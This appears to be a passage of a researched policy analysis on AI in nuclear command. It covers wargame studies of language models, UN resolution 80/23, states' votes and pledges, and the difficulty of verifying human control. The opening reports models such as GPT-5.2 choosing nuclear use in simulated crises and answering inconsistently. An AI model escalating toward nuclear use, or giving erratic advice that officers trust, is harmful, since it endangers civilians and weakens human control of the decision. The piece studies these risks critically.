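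GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of its games in Payne's study, launched in every English run in Touchent's, and chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers in the study by Jensen and colleagues. The results depend heavily on each test's rules and on the method of counting. Payne's headline figure of 95% is the share of games in which nuclear use occurred, and those games averaged 31 decisions between the two players. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, it would still occur in nearly half of games that long. A chance of about 9% would be enough to produce the 95%.

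In the film, the AI systems recommend higher alerts and riskier manoeuvres, so how readily a model threatens others is more relevant than how often it launches. Consistency matters too, because an erratic adviser would be dangerous if a commander asked it once and trusted the answer. When Jensen and colleagues put the same crisis question to a model five times, all five answers agreed in only 43% of cases. In 24%, the model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

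None of these experiments included an officer who had to accept or reject the advice, or compared the models' choices with those of human experts. They also tested general-purpose models, while TLDR learned to agree with a panel of specialists. The results give good reason to distrust an off-the-shelf language model as a crisis adviser, but they cannot show how likely the film's chain of events is.

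### Whether a leader would defer to a machine

*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that such studies start from an unrealistic premise. Using nuclear weapons is a political decision, and leaders will not hand the most important decision of their lives to a machine or follow its advice against their own judgement. Voters would punish an elected leader who proposed it, and autocrats are even less willing to share power. Armed forces also have little need for AI for this, since nuclear plans mostly cover large targets chosen in advance. The commentary cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

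This argument is persuasive about the authority to launch but less so about advice. A leader with a few minutes to decide may be unable to judge the machine's advice independently, because most of what the leader knows will have come from officers and their screens. In the film, duty officers and commanders defer to AI long before a president has to choose. The Chinese procurement study is also weak evidence, since a government would be unlikely to advertise its most secret nuclear projects.

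Payne accepts much of the objection. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," he told Axios, but he added that models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, also predicts that AI will mainly affect how people think about escalation and risk.

AI Frontiers concedes that AI could make nuclear war more likely by fuelling arms races, causing misperception and guiding weapons that leave leaders less time to decide. These risks overlap heavily with the dangers the institute describes, but the two disagree in practice over priorities. The commentary favours regulating hypersonic missiles first and regards measures to keep AI away from nuclear weapons as symbolic. It leaves open how to stop a faulty AI assessment from shaping a leader's judgement.

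### AI in the Doomsday Clock statements

Each year, the Bulletin's Science and Security Board sets the Doomsday Clock to a time before midnight. It consults a Board of Sponsors, which included eight Nobel laureates in 2026. The Science and Security Board explains its decision in a short main statement and longer sections on each threat.

In January 2023 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists moved the Doomsday Clock from 100 to 90 seconds to midnight, mainly because of the war in Ukraine. It kept the same time in 2024, when it warned in the technology section of its statement that putting AI in control of nuclear weapons could pose a direct existential threat.

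The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists moved the Doomsday Clock to 89 seconds to midnight in 2025. In the main statement of *Closer than ever* (2025), its board said that military AI raised questions about how far governments would let machines make decisions, including decisions on nuclear weapons, but did not answer them. In a press release by Dombovari (2025), *Doomsday Clock set at 89 seconds to midnight*, board member Herb Lin asked more precisely how and when, if at all, AI should support the final decision, even if a human always made it.

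The 2025 technology section was more specific, reporting that Russia planned to put AI into its nuclear command systems and that the head of US Strategic Command thought AI could conceivably be used in decision support. It also called the idea that language models could be an existential threat on their own "highly speculative". Tegmark, by contrast, had told TIME that his biggest concern was AI driving humanity extinct in the coming decades. The Bulletin published the institute's film, but its board did not share the institute's wider view of AI.

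In January 2026, the board moved the Clock to 85 seconds to midnight and replaced its earlier question with a request. The main statement from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists urged the United States, Russia and China to hold talks on "meaningful guidelines" for military AI, particularly in nuclear command, but did not specify what the guidelines should forbid. The technology section, *Disruptive technologies* (2026), offered little new evidence about nuclear command. It repeated the Strategic Command remark almost word for word, still describing it as recent, and dropped the sentence about Russia's plans.

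Nobody can say how many of the four seconds between the 2025 and 2026 settings are due to AI, because the board chooses one time for all the dangers and doesn't publish how much each one counts. Its 2026 statement also covered three regional conflicts involving nuclear powers, the approaching end of the New START treaty, climate change and synthetic organisms. Even its remarks on AI were partly about disinformation and the design of pathogens. AI Frontiers is therefore wrong to present the move to 85 seconds as a result of fears about AI in nuclear decisions.

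### Criticism of the Clock

The main complaint against the Clock is that it looks like a measurement. Scientific American pointed out that the artist Martyl Langsdorf chose the original seven minutes to midnight in 1947 because "it looked good to my eye". When the Clock stood at three minutes, the magazine's writer warned that it had little room left to move forward and wondered whether the board would have to start using seconds, which it has since done. According to The Walrus' *The Doomsday Clock*, the Clock moved forward 16 times and back eight times in its first 75 years. All three moves since have been forward.

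The Bulletin replies that the Clock "is not a forecasting tool". It explains in an FAQ, which Transcend reposted, that the board studies past events and existing trends. Daniel Holz, the board's chair, said in 2025 that the purpose was to start a global conversation. This is a reasonable defence of a symbol, but it means campaigners cannot use the Clock's time as evidence that AI has made nuclear war more likely.

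The Clock is also poorly suited to sudden dangers, because a yearly setting can miss a crisis that begins and ends between two announcements. It stood at seven minutes to midnight during the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, and the next change, in 1963, moved it back to 12 minutes. The crisis in *Artificial Escalation* goes from a stray drone to nuclear war in about 90 minutes.

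## What the campaigners asked of governments and the United Nations, and what governments did

### The Future of Life Institute's proposals

In November 2023, four months after its literature survey and film, the Future of Life Institute published its own recommendations in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Chaudhry and Klein, 2023). Chaudhry and Klein urged the United States to ban AI from the highest-risk military decisions or restrict it very tightly. They doubted that having a person approve the final order would do much to prevent escalation. They wanted meaningful human control at each step, and officers who understood the criteria behind any software they used.

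Most of Chaudhry and Klein's other recommendations went beyond nuclear command. They wanted a law requiring human control over every potentially lethal use of force, because a nuclear crisis can begin with conventional weapons. A Pentagon directive already called for "appropriate levels of human judgment", but they thought this could permit very little judgment. They also wanted the United States to promise never to use nuclear weapons first, expand its hotlines with adversaries, and audit and stress-test military AI before buying it. The promise was the least likely to be adopted, since successive American governments have refused to make it. Better hotlines were a more modest request and would help in a crisis whether or not AI had caused it.

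The institute did most of its diplomatic work on nuclear command through the Normandy P5 Initiative, a series of unofficial talks between experts from the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy and the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, ran the talks from January 2022 to December 2024 with the institute's support. They held four in-person roundtables and consulted the five countries' disarmament ambassadors. The institute also describes itself as the UN Secretary-General's designated civil society organisation for recommendations on AI governance, but that role covers AI in general. Its campaign against autonomous weapons is older than its work on nuclear command, and the UN deals with those weapons under a separate resolution.

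The talks led to the Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025), a brief written with the Strategic Foresight Group. The institute took a softer line than in 2023, perhaps because five rival governments would have to agree. It accepted AI as a decision-support tool if people assessed the output and kept control of every nuclear decision. A country that used AI to detect threats would need another source of information to check it against. The launch command would have no electronic connection (an "air gap") to the software used for early warning and decision support.

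An air gap would stop faulty software from sending a launch order by itself, but officers could still read a false warning and pass it on to a leader. The institute acknowledges that the people who brief leaders would use AI to gather their material.

The institute also proposed research into duplicate algorithms trained on different data. Their value depends on how often they make the same mistake. If two systems each raised a false alarm once every thousand days and their errors were unrelated, both would raise one on the same day about once in 2,700 years. If a tenth of the first system's false alarms had a cause that also triggered one in the second, such as an unusual reflection of sunlight, false alarms would coincide about every 27 years.

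The five governments would promise not to use AI to falsify data in one another's nuclear systems, and not to launch cyberattacks on those systems or on crisis hotlines. The institute hoped the five would endorse these measures in a joint political declaration, as a follow-up to their leaders' January 2022 statement on avoiding nuclear war, and that the Security Council would then back the declaration. It thought the declaration was achievable because all five had already made similar statements, alone or in small groups. The brief gives examples for all of them except Russia.

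### The Arms Control Association and the Rome appeal

In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (September 2026), Daryl Kimball called the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but "insufficient", because governments had agreed on no definitions and had no way to hold one another to account. He wanted the major nuclear powers to commit formally to effective human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, ideally in a binding agreement. He suggested they could also hold technical talks on automated "firebreaks" in command systems, which would block AI-enabled actions that led towards nuclear escalation.

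Firebreaks resemble the circuit breakers Paul Scharre has proposed and are more concrete than a general promise. But someone would have to specify in advance which actions lead to escalation, and some of those are conventional, like the 2025 Indian strike that Kimball cites.

Kimball also wants nuclear powers to move away from plans for prompt retaliation and to agree that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack. The first change would probably reduce time pressure more than any rule about software, because a president who did not have to launch within minutes could wait for better information.

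Kimball drew on an appeal that Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts had issued from Rome in July 2026. By his account, they wanted governments to act immediately, with help from AI developers and researchers, to avoid the "reckless integration of AI into nuclear operations". He had spoken that month at the laureates' assembly in nearby Castel Gandolfo, on a panel moderated by John Mecklin of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Jason Pruet of OpenAI was also on the panel, though his presence does not mean that OpenAI endorsed the appeal.

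### What resolution 80/23 asks for

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*. Mexico led the drafting. The resolution has four operative clauses and a preamble in which member states express concern about false outputs, automation bias and shorter response times.

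In the first, the Assembly "demands" that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems until the world has eliminated nuclear weapons. The clause covers all such systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology", so it would apply to a fixed-rule system such as Perimeter as well as to one that uses machine learning.

The second, narrower clause urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that command systems containing AI will remain under human control and will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It also asks them to tell international forums how they carry out these policies, on a voluntary basis and without prejudice to national security. In UN documents, "nuclear-weapon states" often means only the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises. On that reading, the clause excludes India, Pakistan, Israel and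 North Korea.

The third clause calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures to be worked out in existing disarmament forums. The fourth puts the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026.

The resolution defines neither "control" nor "oversight". Under a loose definition, an officer who presses a button whenever the computer recommends it has control. A stricter definition might require time to check the warning, an independent source to check it against, and the authority to reject it. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) lists the meaning of both terms among the questions that diplomats still have to settle. Switzerland voted for the text but complained that it neglected the specific features of human control of nuclear weapons and left the follow-up vague, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd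 plenary meeting* (2025). Egypt, another supporter, regretted that the text had lost much of its ambition in the search for agreement and that the nuclear powers had withheld their support anyway.

General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, even when they use the word "demands," and a country that ignores one breaks no law. The Security Council can impose binding obligations, but its five permanent members all have nuclear weapons, and each has a veto.

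### How the nuclear-armed states voted

The First Committee, which handles disarmament and international security, approved the draft on 31 October 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, dates the vote to 6 November, the day the committee finished its work, but Japan Broadcasting Corporation had already reported the result on 1 November in *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems* (2025). The full Assembly then adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted for it. The table gives the reasons that Mennesson and Harjani report.

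| Country | Vote in the Assembly | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| United States, United Kingdom, France | Against | The text did not reflect AI's possible benefits for nuclear command |
| Russia | Against | The nuclear powers should discuss the subject among themselves first |
| Israel, North Korea | Against | None reported |
| China | Abstained | Similar to those of the other recognised nuclear powers |
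| Pakistan | Abstained | The text ignored risks outside nuclear command, and differences in how countries run their systems and what they disclose |
| India | Abstained | None reported |

The three Western governments' criticism of the text had some merit, because the preamble mentions opportunities for AI only in connection with disarmament and risk reduction and does not mention more accurate early warning. Switzerland made a similar criticism, and Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) returned to their earlier argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both risks and opportunities.

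Still, a missing paragraph about benefits is a weak reason to oppose human control, which all three governments say they support. Mennesson and Harjani suspect that the nuclear powers wanted to stop even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their conduct. The vote on a broader resolution about military AI fits this explanation. The Assembly adopted it by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, and the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists neither France nor the United Kingdom among those who opposed it or abstained. Both governments seem to have been less willing to let the UN discuss their nuclear systems than military AI in general.

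The United States opposed both resolutions. According to Klare, it warned that the broader one could lead to a "global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". It had supported a similar text in 2024. Klare plausibly sees the same outlook behind its vote on nuclear command, but the reason it gave for that vote was that the resolution left out the benefits.

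The First Committee planned to vote on its 2026 drafts between 30 October and 6 November, according to the UN General Assembly's *Report of the First Committee* (2025). Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* covers that session's vote on autonomous weapons. It is unclear whether the committee also voted again on nuclear command.

### Promises outside the General Assembly

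Nuclear powers have been more willing to make promises of their own. In 2022 the United States pledged to keep a human in the loop, but this was a policy that a later president could change. Congress gave the principle some legal support in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which states that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. But this is a statement of policy, and it does not ban any particular system or restrict the software that advises the president.

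In September 2024, 60 countries at a conference in Seoul on military AI affirmed the principle of human control when AI is used in nuclear command. They included the United States, the United Kingdom and France, but not China or Russia. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the narrower principle that humans should keep control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons".

Older forms of arms control were meanwhile failing. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026. The review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty later that year ended without an agreed document, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), so it produced no agreed commitment on AI. The researchers at Perry World House, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania, nevertheless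 think agreements on AI and nuclear weapons might be easier to reach than those on other nuclear questions.

Jack Shanahan, the retired general who had rejected automated launch in 2019, told an Arms Control Association event on 11 September that he hoped the next summit between the United States and China would turn the 2024 statement into practical measures (Shanahan, 2026, *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*). Axios reported that after a summit that month, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents.

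Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, found no mention of the agreement in the written statements released after the talks. Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* that China, in its account, said only that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent's version sounds broader than the 2024 statement because it covers all military decisions made with AI, but without a text, nobody outside the talks can tell what either government thinks it promised.

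At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons urged all nuclear-armed countries to keep their weapons under human control and warned about AI in nuclear command. All nine of those countries boycotted the conference, according to the Associated Press report *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (95.5 WSB, 2026).

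### Machine launch, machine advice and verification

The promises differ most in whether they extend to the warnings and advice that come before a launch order.

| Promise or demand | Who supports it | Does it cover warnings and advice? |
|---|---|---|
| US policy, 2022 | United States; France and the United Kingdom have a similar policy | Yes, where they are "critical to informing" a decision |
| Seoul conference, September 2024 | 60 countries, including those three | In general terms |
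| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | United States and China | No |
| Resolution 80/23, December 2025 | 118 countries, none with nuclear weapons | Yes, through control of the whole command system |
| Reported Trump–Xi agreement, November 2026 | United States and China, according to Bessent | Unclear, since there is no text |

Most governments would give up little by banning machines from launching nuclear weapons, because few are known to want this. But officials or experts in the United States, China and Russia present AI as useful for early warning and for supporting command decisions, according to a comparison reproduced in *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF. Shanahan thinks the greatest danger may lie in these uses, where software speeds up decisions and shapes "what commanders believe to be true". If he is right, such a ban would not address the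 larger risk.

Even the simpler ban would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but they could not be sure that launch software would always wait for an officer's approval, because someone could change that setting after the inspection. A country could more easily demonstrate a manual switch or an air gap, but it would still have to admit foreigners to its most secret command posts, and the inspectors could not rule out a second system elsewhere.

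Limits on advice would also be difficult to set, because software that summarises intelligence influences what a leader thinks the choices are. Governments would first have to agree where a summary ends and a recommendation begins. They would then need to know how officers treated the output under pressure, which examining the code could not show. The Future of Life Institute concedes that demanding transparency from rival nuclear powers may be "utopian" and leaves it for the distant future. It would start with explainability, meaning that a country's own officers can understand why their software reached a conclusion.

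That is a sensible place to start, because a country would benefit from it even if its rivals cheated. The same is true of the safety reviews that the Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed country to conduct, and of the regular national audits that the institute proposes. These measures could make accidents less likely, but they would not reassure rivals that could not see the results.

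### Whether the campaigners influenced governments

Judging by the dates, the campaigners can claim little credit for the basic promise of human control. The United States made its pledge in 2022, before the institute's film or Klare's report, and France and the United Kingdom describe their own policy as long-standing. The institute's 2025 brief came after the Seoul conference and the Biden–Xi statement and cited both as precedents.

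The Normandy talks are more likely to have had influence, since they began in 2022 and reached disarmament ambassadors and military officials. But the institute supported the talks rather than running them, and access to officials does not show that the talks changed any policy. The final roundtable took place about three weeks after Biden and Xi made their statement. The five governments are not known to have issued the joint declaration that the institute proposed.

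Parts of resolution 80/23 resemble the institute's requests. In February 2025 the institute asked the five powers to publish nuclear doctrines that covered AI, and ten months later the Assembly urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies on the same subject. But the idea was not unique to the institute. The resolution cites statements by governments and no campaigner's work, and the delegates from Egypt, Switzerland and Japan credited Mexico. The campaigners have clearly reached specialists, since Mennesson and Harjani's commentary on the resolution links to publications from the institute, the Arms Control Association's journal and the Bulletin. Stronger evidence that they influenced the resolution would be an official who credited one of the groups, or a draft that changed after a meeting with them.

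American policy has moved away from the campaigners' more demanding requests. Perry World House quotes Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, on developing "limited options" to manage nuclear escalation in conventional wars, which is hard to reconcile with a promise to use nuclear weapons only to deter nuclear attack. Klare had asked governments to consider separating conventional and nuclear capabilities. In his July speech for the Arms Control Association, Kimball quoted the commander of US nuclear forces, who in October 2024 saw potential in AI for "more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities".
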